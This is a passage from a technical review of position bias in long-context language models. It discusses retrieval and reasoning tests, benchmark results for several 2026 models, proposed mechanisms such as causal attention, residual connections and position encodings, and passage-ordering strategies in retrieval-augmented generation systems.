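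The 2023 results are harder to reconcile with this idea. Twenty documents filled nearly three quarters of GPT-3.5-Turbo's 4,000-token window but less than a fifth of the window of its 16,000-token version. If fullness determined the curve, the smaller window should have produced much less primacy, but the two versions had almost identical position curves. Perhaps the 4,000-token version could process more and OpenAI limited its input. In that case, dividing input length by the advertised window gives the wrong fullness, and an outside tester can't easily find the model's actual limit.

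Vicuna's results fit better. Twenty documents nearly filled the 4,000-token version's window, and that version showed less primacy and more recency than the 16,000-token version, though the two tests also differed in other ways.

Many current models have context windows of a million tokens. Twenty short passages fill about 0.3% of such a window, far below the 6% at which Veseli and colleagues started testing, so their results can't be used to predict the curve for an ordinary retrieval prompt. The results are more relevant to very long prompts, such as a whole archive of contracts, which a tester should try at lengths both below and above half the window.

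Such tests are expensive. Veseli and colleagues put the cost of running all their experiments on GPT-4 Turbo at about $10,000. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). At that price, asking 200 questions at three positions with million-token prompts would cost $4,800 for input alone.

### Finding a fact and reasoning from it

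Veseli and colleagues wrote a retrieval question and a reasoning question about each passage. In an example about ages, the retrieval question is whether Julie is younger than Julian, which the passage states. The reasoning question is whether Samantha is younger than Julian, which requires combining two statements. Accuracy varied with position in a similar way for both kinds of question, but was about 10 points lower for reasoning.

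When a model got the retrieval question right, it also got the paired reasoning question right 72% to 82% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 35% to 52% when it got the retrieval question wrong. Among pairs with a correct retrieval answer, the reasoning curve was much flatter, and for Mistral-Small-24B it was nearly flat. Among the other pairs, it dipped sharply in the middle. The researchers concluded that most of the position bias in reasoning comes from failures to find the relevant text.

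This is plausible, but the yes-or-no format weakens the evidence. In the published examples, both questions in a pair have the same right answer. Suppose a model answers "no" whenever it overlooks the passage. It will get both questions right when the answer is "no", even without the passage, but when the answer is "yes" it will get a question wrong each time it overlooks the passage. The two scores will then be correlated even if finding the passage for one question is independent of finding it for the other.

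Here is an invented case. The model overlooks the passage 10% of the time when it is last and 60% of the time when it is in the middle, independently for each question. It never makes a mistake in reasoning, and half of the right answers are "yes". The table shows its accuracy on the reasoning questions, in percent:

| Pairs included | Passage last | Passage in the middle | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
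| All | 95 | 70 | 25 |
| Retrieval answer right | 95 | 83 | 12 |
| Retrieval answer wrong | 90 | 40 | 50 |

Keeping only the pairs with a correct retrieval answer halves the gap, and keeping only the other pairs doubles it. The researchers found the same pattern, but here it comes entirely from the model's tendency to answer "no".

The real results show signs of such a habit. A model that missed the facts and guessed evenly would be right about half the time, but Llama-3.3-70B was right only 15% of the time on questions about applying a rule after a wrong retrieval answer. A tester could avoid the problem by giving half of the pairs opposite right answers, or by asking questions that need a name or a number instead of yes or no.

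### Moving a whole task through the input

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, tested nine models from Chinese developers on inputs of about 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. Their main task was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each prompt had one target problem, in the middle or at the end, and one of three kinds of filler: other problems with worked solutions, other problems without answers, or unrelated prose from Wikipedia and news articles. They used 50 target problems for each combination of conditions. They did not test targets at the start of the input, so the results can show recency but not primacy.

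The table gives percent accuracy at the longest input length. The last four models are newer, and the researchers did not test them with prose.

| Model | Solved problems: end | Middle | Unanswered problems: end | Middle | Prose: end | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94 | 0 | 92 | 4 | 90 | 58 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96 | 8 | 98 | 4 | 98 | 100 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90 | 56 | 82 | 34 | 86 | 72 |
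| Kimi k2.5 | 98 | 92 | 96 | 60 | 98 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 76 | 98 | 96 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 | 68 | 84 | 30 | – | – |
| GLM-5.1 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 50 | – | – |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94 | 96 | 98 | 64 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 96 | 100 | 82 | – | – |

With solved problems as filler, the drop in score from the end position to the middle ranged from zero for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 88 points for MiMo-v2-Flash and 94 for Qwen2.5-7B. MiMo-v2-Flash's loss grew with input length, from 12 points at 8,000 tokens to 24 at 32,000 and 88 at 64,000. Qwen2.5-7B already lost 86 points at 8,000 tokens.

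The kind of filler mattered at least as much as the problem's position. MiMo-v2-Flash could find and solve a problem in the middle of 64,000 tokens of prose, but it nearly always failed when the filler was other problems. Only Qwen2.5-7B clearly lost accuracy with prose filler, by about 30 points at the two longer lengths.

Small differences in the table are weak evidence because each cell covers only 50 problems. Of the 27 comparisons with solved problems (nine models at three lengths), only six remained significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. When the researchers repeated DeepSeek-V3.2's test among unanswered problems with a different random seed, its score at the middle position was 90% instead of 76%. They also used a significance test that treats the two positions as separate samples. If the same 50 problems appeared at both positions, as the fixed seed suggests,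 McNemar's test could have detected smaller drops.

### Which problem the models answered

To find out why models failed, Zhang and colleagues checked whether each wrong answer was the right answer to one of the filler problems. For the five older models, this was true of 76% of wrong answers when the target problem was in the middle of the input and 22% when it was at the end.

Some of these matches are coincidences, because answers to school mathematics problems are often small whole numbers, and coincidences become more likely as the number of filler problems grows. Comparing each wrong answer with the filler from a different prompt of the same length would show how common they are. But coincidence is not a serious possibility for Qwen2.5-7B with 8,000 tokens of solved problems, where every wrong answer in the middle condition matched the answer to the last problem in the prompt. The model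 was either answering that problem or copying its solution.

The researchers also repeated the target problem, either twice in the middle or once in the middle and once at the end. These are results for four of the models at 8,000 tokens, each with the filler that harmed it most (accuracy in percent):

| Model | End | Middle | Twice in the middle | Middle and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90 | 4 | 4 | 94 |
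| MiMo-v2-Flash | 98 | 22 | 70 | 98 |
| Kimi k2.5 | 94 | 40 | 92 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 68 | 72 | 96 |

With a copy at the end, all nine models came within 4 points of their ordinary end score. Zhang and colleagues describe this as consistent with a positional explanation, but it is weak evidence for one because the prompt is almost the same as the ordinary end prompt, with an extra copy in the middle for the model to ignore. The result confirms that the models can solve the problems, which the end scores had already shown. At 64,000 tokens, however, Qwen2.5-7B and GLM-4.7-FlashX fell 10 and 12 points short of their end scores even with the copy at the end.

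The prompts with both copies in the middle are more informative, because Kimi k2.5's score rose from 40% to 92% even though neither copy was near the end. A problem that appears twice may stand out among dozens that appear once, so Kimi probably failed mainly at identifying which problem to solve. The second copy did not improve Qwen2.5-7B's score.

This limits what the study can show about retrieval prompts, where the gold document moves and the question stays in place. A mathematics problem contains both the evidence and the question, so they move together. When the target problem is in the middle, the model reads thousands of tokens of other problems after the question before answering. The drop therefore combines the effects of evidence position and question position, and the wrong answers suggest that question position accounts for much of it.

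The paper doesn't show the prompt, so it is unclear how a model was supposed to tell the target from the other unanswered problems. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 82%, which it could not have done by choosing at random among hundreds of problems, so there must have been some cue. A clearer cue might have raised the middle scores considerably.

The results are still a useful warning for anyone who puts an instruction in the middle of a long prompt full of similar requests, such as an archive of support emails. To isolate the effect of the evidence's position, a tester could give every problem a random label, end every prompt with a line such as "Solve problem K7", and move only problem K7.

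Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller test with multiple-choice science questions and 8,000 tokens of filler with worked solutions. All nine models did worse in the middle, by 6 to 40 points, but only Qwen2.5-7B's drop was significant on its own. If position had no effect and the models' results were independent, all nine would change in the same direction only about 1 time in 256. The results are not fully independent, because the models answered the same kind of questions with the same kind of filler, but the agreement is still fairly good evidence of an effect.

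When the filler was unanswered questions, three of the models scored 28 to 46 points lower than they did without filler, even with the science question at the end, which is usually the best position.

### Older and newer releases

Four of the models in the study by Zhang and colleagues have a later release from the same developer. With 64,000 tokens of solved problems, the drop shrank from 88 points in the earlier MiMo model to 32 in the later one, and from 34 points to nothing between the two GLM models. The later DeepSeek and Kimi models had little room to improve, since the earlier releases had lost at most 6 points.

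These gains may have causes other than release date. The older MiMo and GLM models are "Flash" versions, a name developers usually give to smaller and cheaper models, while the newer ones are flagships. Three of the four newer models also use sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier tokens.

With unanswered problems as filler, the newer models lost 16 to 56 points, depending on the model and length. At 64,000 tokens, most of them did about as badly as their predecessors:

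| Developer | Older release, points lost | Newer release, points lost |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 22 | 18 |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | 36 | 34 |
| Zhipu (GLM) | 48 | 50 |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | 94 | 54 |

Reasoning before answering did not clearly reduce the drop in accuracy for the newer models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro had reasoning on and GLM-5.1 had it off, but the sizes of their drops did not correspond to that setting. Longer inputs did not always make the drop larger. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 32 points at 8,000 tokens and 18 at 64,000.

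Progress also varied by task. On the science questions, the newer MiMo model lost 22 points in the middle, compared with 6 for the older one. Developers who upgrade a model should therefore repeat the position test on their own task, even if the new model has a flatter curve on another.

These large drops are consistent with the small gaps that Li and colleagues found in recent models, because picking out one document among random ones is much easier than identifying one unanswered problem among hundreds. Recent models seem to have overcome much of the position bias in easy document tests, but there is little evidence on how they handle harder distractors at these lengths.

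### What is known about the strongest models

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on its index of model capabilities and GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon. No position curve was found for any of the three. The launch announcements, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), have no section on long inputs, though a system card or an independent test may include a curve.

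For slightly older models, there are scores by input length, averaged over positions. Many come from MRCR, a test that LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* describes as finding one particular instance of a repeated request in a long, artificial conversation. For example, the user might ask for a poem about the same animal several times, and the model would later have to reproduce the third poem. The table gives average scores, in percent, on the version with eight such instances:

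| Model | 256,000–512,000 tokens | 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 24.5 (at 1 million) |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 36.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 76 (at 1 million) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5 | 73.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 | 96.3 |

The first three rows come from *Long Context Benchmarks*, a March 2026 commentary. The last two come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which gives each model's highest score at any level of reasoning effort. Within a year, OpenAI's models went from failing most of the longest MRCR tests to passing nearly all of them.

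GPT-6 Astra has a window of a million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, so the two length ranges fall on either side of half the window. If Veseli and colleagues are right, late text should gain an advantage over early text in the longer range. The averages can't show whether it does, but they do limit how large a position effect could be. Suppose that the target replies are spread evenly over five parts of the conversation and that all the errors fall in one part. If M is the average score in percent, the score in that part is

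lowest possible score = 100 − 5 × (100 − M)

For GPT-6 Astra in the longer range, this gives 81.5%, so the model could still do noticeably worse in one fifth of the conversation. Its score of 100.0% in the shorter range leaves almost no room for a position effect. For GPT-5.6 Sol in the longer range, the result is below zero, so the model could have failed completely in one fifth of the conversation and still reached its average.

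A perfect score also makes MRCR less useful for detecting bias, as with the easy planted-sentence tests. GPT-6 Astra might still show a position effect on harder material.

Anyone with the individual MRCR results could plot scores by the position of the target reply. But targets later in the conversation also tend to be later instances, and the eighth of eight poems may be harder to identify than the first because the model has to count further. Comparing only requests for the same instance, such as the third poem, at different positions would avoid this problem.

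Anthropic's long-context results are also averages. Agentpedia reports figures from the company's system card for GraphWalks, which tests whether a model can follow links through a large network described in the prompt. Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 with 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with a million, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a million-token context window for Fable 5, which has the same capabilities as Mythos 5, so the longer test probably fills Mythos 5's window. The relevant links may be scattered across the prompt, so we can't tell from Mythos 5's 11.7-point drop which part of the prompt it handled badly.

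Zhang and colleagues searched what the developers of the four newer Chinese models had published by May 10, 2026, for results on seven long-context benchmarks, including the needle test, RULER and LongBench. None of the seven appeared in the main result tables, where coding and agent benchmarks filled 20 of the 28 possible places. Four long-context results appeared in other tables, for a base model or a small experimental one.

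The audit did not cover OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and its list did not include MRCR. Adding the missing benchmarks to the result tables might not reveal position effects. Of the 11 long-context benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, only the needle test and RULER make position a main variable, and developers may still report a RULER score as a single average. Six of the 11, including LongBench, do not control position.

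## Finding the cause of a drop in accuracy

A position curve shows where a model loses accuracy but not why. Researchers have proposed four main causes, and several may affect the same model.

One possible cause of position bias is the combination of causal attention, which lets early tokens influence all later ones, and residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output so that a token keeps part of its earlier representation. Another is position encoding, which gives the attention mechanism information about how far apart two tokens are. Common kinds weaken attention as that distance grows. Models also tend to put a lot of attention on the first few tokens, called attention sinks, whatever their content. Finally, the useful part of the training text may usually be at the beginning or the end.

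| Possible cause | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal attention with residual connections | The same curve in an untrained network, and a flat one in models whose tokens draw on text to both sides | A causal model with no early advantage |
| Position encodings that favour near tokens | Recency shrinks when a tester weakens the encoding | Recency in a model that has no encoding |
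| Attention sinks | Primacy shrinks when a tester blocks attention to the first tokens | The block makes no difference |
| Training text | Training that balances positions flattens the curve | Very different training texts produce the same curve |

### Causal attention and early text

If causal attention causes the drop, a model without it should have a flatter accuracy curve. Liu and colleagues tested this on Flan-UL2, an encoder-decoder model. Its encoder lets each prompt token use text on both sides, and a separate decoder then writes the answer. Accuracy differed by only 1.9 points between the best and worst positions when the prompt fit within 2,048 tokens, the longest input used in training. With longer prompts, accuracy fell when the relevant text was in the middle.

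This evidence is mixed. The encoder attends in both directions at any length, so causal attention in the prompt can't explain the curve beyond 2,048 tokens. The 1.9-point gap is also not far from that of some causal models, such as MPT-30B-Instruct, which had a gap of 4.0 points with ten documents. A second encoder-decoder model, Flan-T5-XXL, adds little evidence because it was trained on 512-token inputs, and ten documents are about three times as long.

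Behera and colleagues approached the question from the other side, with state-space models. They compared three models of similar size and with the same training text (in points, with 95% intervals):

| Model | Primacy | Recency |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 5.2 (3.2 to 7.2) | 7.5 (5.4 to 9.7) |
| State-space, version 1 | −0.1 (−1.6 to 1.4) | 7.7 (5.8 to 9.7) |
| State-space, version 2 | −1.8 (−3.4 to −0.3) | 10.5 (8.6 to 12.4) |

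The Transformer's primacy was 5.3 points higher than one state-space model's and 7.0 points higher than the other's, and both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. State-space models also process text strictly from left to right and have residual connections, so those two features are not enough to produce primacy. Attention is the obvious candidate, but the models also differ in depth and position encoding.

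The fairest comparison is between a pure state-space model and a hybrid with some attention layers, because the two have the same training data, tokenizer, size and depth. The hybrid showed 1.9 points more primacy, but this difference could be due to chance, so the role of attention is likely but unproven. Across five pairs of Transformers and state-space models of different sizes, the gap in primacy was near zero in the two smallest pairs and between 5.3 and 6.9 points in the other three. The smallest Transformer answered only 0.9% of questions correctly even when given the gold document alone, so it could hardly have shown a position effect.

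There is a mathematical reason to suspect attention. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, tracked how much each input token contributes to later representations. Take three tokens, each of which attends equally to itself and to everything before it. After one layer, the third token's representation is an equal mixture of all three. But the second token's representation is now half made up of the first token, so the next layer picks up the first token both directly and through the second. The third token's mixture changes like this (in percent):

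| Layers | From token 1 | From token 2 | From token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 61.1 | 27.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 78.7 | 17.6 | 3.7 |

Wu and colleagues proved that the same happens with unequal attention, provided that the model's weights stay within certain bounds. After t layers, the contribution of the token in place j (for any j above 1) is at most

C × (1 − (j − 1)ε)^t

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. With enough layers, everything comes from the first token. The theorem covers networks made only of attention layers. It predicts pure primacy, which is not what deep trained models show, so something must work in the other direction.

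### Residual connections, position encodings and late text

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) adds residual connections to the equal-attention model. Part of the final token's representation then passes unchanged through every layer, which gives that token a large influence on the output and makes the influence curve U-shaped. Influence here means how much the output changes when an input token's representation changes slightly. Chowdhury tested this result by measuring influence in Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model, with random weights and 2,048-token inputs. The measurements closely matched the formula, and removing the position encoding made almost no difference. A U-shaped influence curve can therefore arise without training or position encodings.

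This U may not have much to do with documents. In Chowdhury's formula, influence falls steadily from the first token to the second-to-last, then jumps at the last token. In a question-last prompt, that token belongs to a cue such as "Answer:", so the last document would have less influence than the middle one, which is the opposite of recency. In the trained version of Qwen2, the late peak covered the last 10% to 15% of the tokens, enough for two or three documents out of twenty. Training therefore seems to turn a spike at one token into an advantage for late text. The dip in the middle remained. The highest influence was about 100 times the lowest before training and about 1,000 times afterwards, though some of that increase may come from sharp local peaks that the model learned at document boundaries.

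In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) proved that causal masking moves influence towards the start of the input, while stronger residual connections and encodings that favour near tokens move it towards the end. The proof assumes a mild condition on how attention shifts from one token to the next. They then measured the balance between attention and residual connections in each layer of ten trained models and used it to predict where in the input influence would concentrate. Their predictions were off by 9% of the input length on average, compared with 62% for a theory that includes only attention.

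Herasimchyk and colleagues also tested the theory by strengthening or weakening the attention layers of six models. It correctly predicted whether primacy and recency of influence would rise or fall in all 24 comparisons. This is better evidence than a good fit, but the main measurements used inputs of only 256 tokens, shorter than two documents from the 2023 test. They leave the link between influence and correct answers to future work, and Chowdhury does not claim one either.

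Position encodings can pull influence towards the end without producing a U. One kind, ALiBi, lowers the attention score by a fixed amount m for every token of distance. For an attention-only network with t layers, Wu and colleagues found that influence is greatest at a distance of about

t / (e^m − 1)

tokens. With 32 layers and m = 0.1, that is about 304 tokens back. Adding layers moves the peak towards the start of the prompt, and a stronger penalty moves it towards the end. But there is only one peak, whereas a U needs two.

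Recency doesn't require such an encoding, because the original state-space design has none and still had a recency of 7.7 points. This is weak evidence about Transformers, though, since a model that keeps a running summary of the text may favour recent material because later text overwrites earlier text.

### Why the architecture does not guarantee a U

Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, used simple counterexamples to show that the architecture does not produce a U shape for every possible set of weights. Claims in some of this work that the architecture guarantees the U shape are therefore too strong if they are meant to cover every set.

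In one case, the network has causal attention, but the matrices that determine what attention passes on are all zero, so early tokens gain nothing from the causal structure. In another, the network has only residual connections, and training scores its predictions equally at every position, so every position has the same influence. Residual connections pass on any late advantage that exists at the output, but they don't create one. That advantage exists when a test scores only the answer after the final token, as position tests do.

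The two effects can even cancel. Suppose residual connections contribute 1, 0.5 and 1 at the start, middle and end, and attention contributes −1, 0.5 and −1. Influence is the square of the contribution, so each effect alone produces a U shape. Together, the contributions sum to 0, 1 and 0, which puts all the influence in the middle.

Nobody would use these networks as language models, so the examples disprove the claim that the curve must be a U, but not the claim that it usually is. They are also compatible with Chowdhury's result, which concerns random weights. Huan and Yuan do prove that the curve is a U if the early effect of attention and the late effect of residual connections are both large enough compared with everything in the middle, allowing for cancellation. A researcher would have to check this condition for each trained model.

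### Correcting attention directly

Influence and attention matter to a tester only if they reduce the model's accuracy. Hsieh and colleagues tested this by measuring Vicuna's attention and then changing it. They averaged the attention that each of twenty documents received just before the model answered. Documents at both ends received more than those in the middle, even after the researchers shuffled them, so the pattern did not depend on content. They then looked at questions that Vicuna got wrong when the gold document was in tenth place. In 74% of these, the document that best matched the wording of Vicuna's answer was among the ten with the most attention, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

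That is only a correlation. To intervene, they treated attention as a sum:

attention to a document = its relevance + the bias of its position

To remove the effect of position from Vicuna's attention scores, researchers put the same dummy document in each position, measured the attention it received, and subtracted this from the attention to the real document there. With the gold document in the middle of twenty, the corrected score ranked it in the top three 68% of the time. Uncorrected attention did so 21% of the time, hardly better than the 15% expected from a random ranking. Vicuna's attention therefore did depend on which document was relevant, but the position effect hid this.

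Finally, they redistributed attention among the documents according to the corrected scores, in the upper half of the model's layers. The table shows accuracy with twenty documents for Vicuna and for Tulu, another small open model (in percent):

| Model and questions | Attention | 1st | 10th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, Google searches | Original | 71.9 | 47.3 | 50.7 |
| | Corrected | 66.4 | 56.2 | 51.8 |
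| Tulu, Google searches | Original | 56.9 | 35.3 | 46.6 |
| | Corrected | 57.2 | 43.1 | 61.5 |
| Vicuna, fictional people | Original | 53.7 | 43.6 | 60.2 |
| | Corrected | 57.8 | 51.2 | 68.8 |
| Tulu, fictional people | Original | 80.4 | 60.3 | 95.8 |
| | Corrected | 82.2 | 75.2 | 96.1 |

With the gold document in the middle, accuracy rose by about 5 to 15 points in every test, including those with ten documents. Because the researchers changed only the attention, this is good evidence that how attention is spread over documents causes part of the drop.

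This improvement is weaker evidence that position bias in attention causes the drop in accuracy, because the method also gives extra weight to documents that look relevant. Tulu's accuracy on the search questions rose by 14.9 points with the gold document last, a position that a U-shaped pattern already favours, but by only 7.8 points with it in the middle. Removing position bias alone shouldn't produce a larger gain at the end than in the middle. A control that favours relevant documents without subtracting the bias would show how much each part contributes.

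Hsieh and colleagues did not identify where the bias in attention comes from. Attention sinks could explain the part that favors early positions. Within one family of Transformers, Behera and colleagues found that primacy varied with the amount of attention on the first tokens. But those models also differed in size, and the researchers did not complete a valid test of blocking the sink. Also, the first tokens in the 2023 layout belong to the instruction, so a sink there wouldn't necessarily help the first document.

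### Fine-tuning, size and training text

Accuracy can dip in the middle positions without instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, although this training might create primacy because the instruction often comes first in the examples. Liu and colleagues found the dip in both MPT-30B-Instruct and its base model, which had no such training. The gap between the best and worst positions was smaller in the instruction-tuned model, at around 4 points compared with nearly 10. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, further training reduced the gap from 20 points to 10.

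Model size seemed to matter more. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters favoured only late documents, while the versions with 13 and 70 billion favoured both early and late ones. Liu and colleagues suggested that earlier studies had found no primacy because their models were too small. Later results don't support a general size threshold for primacy. The Transformer in the comparison with state-space models showed clear primacy with only 2.8 billion parameters. Vicuna and Tulu, both 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models with further training, showed primacy of 24.6 and 21.6 points on the search questions.

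The prompt may explain some of this conflict. Hsieh and colleagues put the question both before and after the documents, which can increase primacy bias. Running Vicuna and the original Llama 2 in both layouts would show how much of the difference comes from the prompt and how much from Vicuna's further training.

The cleanest test of whether training text causes the drop comes from very small networks. Wu and colleagues trained attention-only networks to read eight labelled items followed by a query and give the label of the matching item. When the match was equally likely to be in any position, the networks favoured early items, more strongly with more layers, but accuracy did not follow a U-shaped curve. When the match was always first or last in training, two-layer networks with position encodings did worst in the middle, while a causal network without position encodings learned only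 the advantage for early items.

In Wu and colleagues' setting, the U in accuracy required both a bias in the data and an encoding that let the network learn it. Chowdhury's untrained networks had a U without either, but it was in influence, not accuracy. Wu and colleagues' result, obtained with eight items, may not hold for a language model's training set, where nobody controls the position of the useful text.

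Behera and colleagues compared two versions of a state-space model, one trained on the Pile and the other on SlimPajama. Overall accuracy changed, but the differences in primacy (−0.7 points, interval −3.0 to 1.6) and recency (−1.6 points, interval −4.4 to 1.2) could be due to chance. This doesn't rule out training text as a cause. Both sets are broad mixtures of web pages, books, code and papers, so the useful text may appear in similar positions in both. The comparison also used a kind of model that showed no primacy, so a change in training text could not have reduced it. A stronger test would train the same Transformer twice, once on ordinary text and once on text with the useful part moved to random positions.

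## Measuring position effects in a working retrieval system

Unlike a controlled test, a working system may put no gold document or several in a prompt, and its retriever usually returns hard distractors too. Most retrievers also sort passages from highest score to lowest, so a passage's position depends on how well it matches the question.

This makes accuracy figures from a system's logs hard to interpret. When the gold passage is ranked eighth, seven other passages matched the question better, and the question may also be hard for the reader. If accuracy is lower for gold passages ranked eighth than for those ranked first, position is only one possible reason.

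Missing evidence can matter more than passage order, especially when a question needs several facts, because reordering can't supply a fact that the retriever missed. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* used news questions whose answers each depended on two to four facts from different articles. The top ten passages contained at least one of those facts for 82% of questions, but all of them for only 19%. On 50 questions, GPT-5 answered 60% correctly from the top ten passages and 86% when the prompt contained every necessary article plus 20 others.

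### Ordering strategies on real search results

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, tested how much position bias matters in working retrieval systems. They took questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, and searched about 27 million Wikipedia passages with four pipelines. The pipelines used either BM25 or BGE, a neural retriever, with or without a reranker, a second model that reorders the top 25 results. Qwen 2.5 7B and three Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters answered the questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged which passages contained the answer and which responses were correct.

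They began with a controlled test on 500 questions from each dataset, moving one gold passage among four others. These are Qwen's results (accuracy in percent):

| Other passages | Gold 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four weak distractors | 80.8 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| Three weak, a hard one 3rd | 75.1 | 73.8 | – | 72.4 | 76.7 |
| Three weak, a hard one 5th | 72.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 73.2 | – |

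The harm done by the hard distractor also depended on its position. Over the three gold positions that both rows share, it lowered accuracy by 6.1 points in third place and 7.4 in fifth. When the prompt contained no gold passage, Qwen answered instead of abstaining 36% to 44% of the time with the hard distractor first or last, and 28% to 34% of the time with it in between. So a misleading passage has more influence in the same positions where a gold passage does.

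The researchers then gave the readers real search results for another 500 questions from each dataset, using the top five or top ten passages in five different orders:

- Ranked order puts the highest-ranked passage first.
- Reversed order puts it last, next to the question.
- Random order ignores rank.
- The gold-favouring order puts the highest-ranked passages where a gold passage did best in the controlled test. For Qwen with five passages, the top result went fifth and the next one first.
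- The distractor-limiting order puts them where a hard distractor did least harm, so for Qwen the top result went third.

The table shows accuracy with five passages, in percent:

| Reader and pipeline | Ranked | Reversed | Random | Gold-favouring | Distractor-limiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, BGE and reranker | 68.5 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 71.7 | 70.8 |
| Qwen 7B, BGE | 68.0 | 69.0 | 68.4 | 68.8 | 67.5 |
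| Qwen 7B, BM25 and reranker | 59.3 | 60.2 | 59.8 | 59.8 | 58.8 |
| Qwen 7B, BM25 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 51.0 | 51.0 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3B, BGE and reranker | 65.8 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 66.2 |
| Llama 8B, BGE and reranker | 69.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 69.6 | 69.3 |
| Llama 70B, BGE and reranker | 74.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 75.5 |

None of these orders differed significantly from random order. With ten passages, the only significant difference was for Qwen with BGE and no reranker, where the gold-favouring order scored 71.0% and random order 68.9%. Across the 56 comparisons with random order, chance alone would produce about three significant results.

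Cuconasu and colleagues argue that the two position effects cancel out, because an order that puts gold passages in favourable positions tends to put hard distractors there as well. They found at least one hard distractor in BGE's top ten for 63% of queries, or 66% with the reranker, compared with 51% for BM25 alone. They conclude that position bias has only a marginal effect in real systems.

### How far this conclusion reaches

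The study is good evidence that elaborate ordering schemes are not worth building for systems like these, but weaker evidence that order can be ignored, partly because the readers showed little position bias. Qwen showed the strongest position effect of the four readers, yet its best and worst gold positions differed by only 3.7 points among weak distractors. The prompts were also short, at roughly 1,300 tokens for five passages and 2,600 for ten. A reader with a larger bias, or a prompt with fifty passages, could give a different result.

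The reader models could also answer many of the questions without retrieved passages, which limited how much passage order could affect accuracy. Across the three datasets, Llama 70B averaged 72% with no passages and 74% to 75% with five. On PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects, the smaller models could answer far fewer questions without passages, and the position of the gold passage affected their accuracy more. Questions about a company's private files are probably more like those in PopQA than those in the other two datasets.

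Cancellation is a plausible explanation, but the published averages are not a direct test of it. If it is right, order should matter more for queries whose results contain no hard distractor, which a tester could check by analysing those queries separately. Another possible explanation is that many queries had several gold passages, so at least one was in a good position whatever the order.

The significance tests compared each strategy with a random-order baseline, but most systems use ranked order. Reversed order scored higher than ranked order in 12 of the 14 combinations of reader, pipeline and number of passages, and the average gain across all 14 was 1.0 point. These results are not independent, because the combinations share the same questions, but they suggest that putting the best passage next to the question helps slightly.

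The largest difference was 2.8 points, for Qwen with BGE and the reranker. The true effect is probably smaller, because this is the largest of 14 differences. Still, a net difference of 42 out of 1,500 questions would be significant under McNemar's test unless more than about 460 answers switched between right and wrong when the order changed. If that many did, order would matter a lot to individual users even though the averages were close.

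### Studies that find an effect of order

In *Lost but Not Only in the Middle* (2025), Hutter, Rau and colleagues found larger effects with prompts of five or ten passages. They added a gold passage to three kinds of context: random passages, BM25 results without the answer, and ordinary BM25 results, some of which also contained the answer. Their three larger readers showed no significant bias with random passages but clear bias with both kinds of BM25 results.

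With five passages and hard distractors, Llama 2's performance on Natural Questions fell by 12.45% when the gold passage moved from first place to last. With random distractors, it fell by 1.16%. Mixtral's performance rose after the same move, by 6.81% with hard distractors and 1.95% with random ones. An ordering rule that improves one model's performance may therefore reduce another's.

These results are compatible with those of Cuconasu and colleagues. Hutter and colleagues put a gold passage in every prompt and moved it regardless of its rank, so they measured the reader's bias rather than how much accuracy a real system loses to it. They also used older readers.

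Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki (2025), in *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found a smaller effect on questions that require several passages. With five passages in the prompt, exact match was 54.5% when the gold passages were at the beginning, 53.9% when they were in the middle and 55.7% when they were at the end. They then added an ordering step to a full system, putting the passages judged most relevant last. Exact match rose by 0.3 points on one dataset, 0.2 on another and not at all on the third. Their significance tests compared the final system with their baseline, so they don't isolate the effect of the ordering step. Adding a single distractor lowered performance on two-step questions by more than 26%, a much larger effect than that of passage order.

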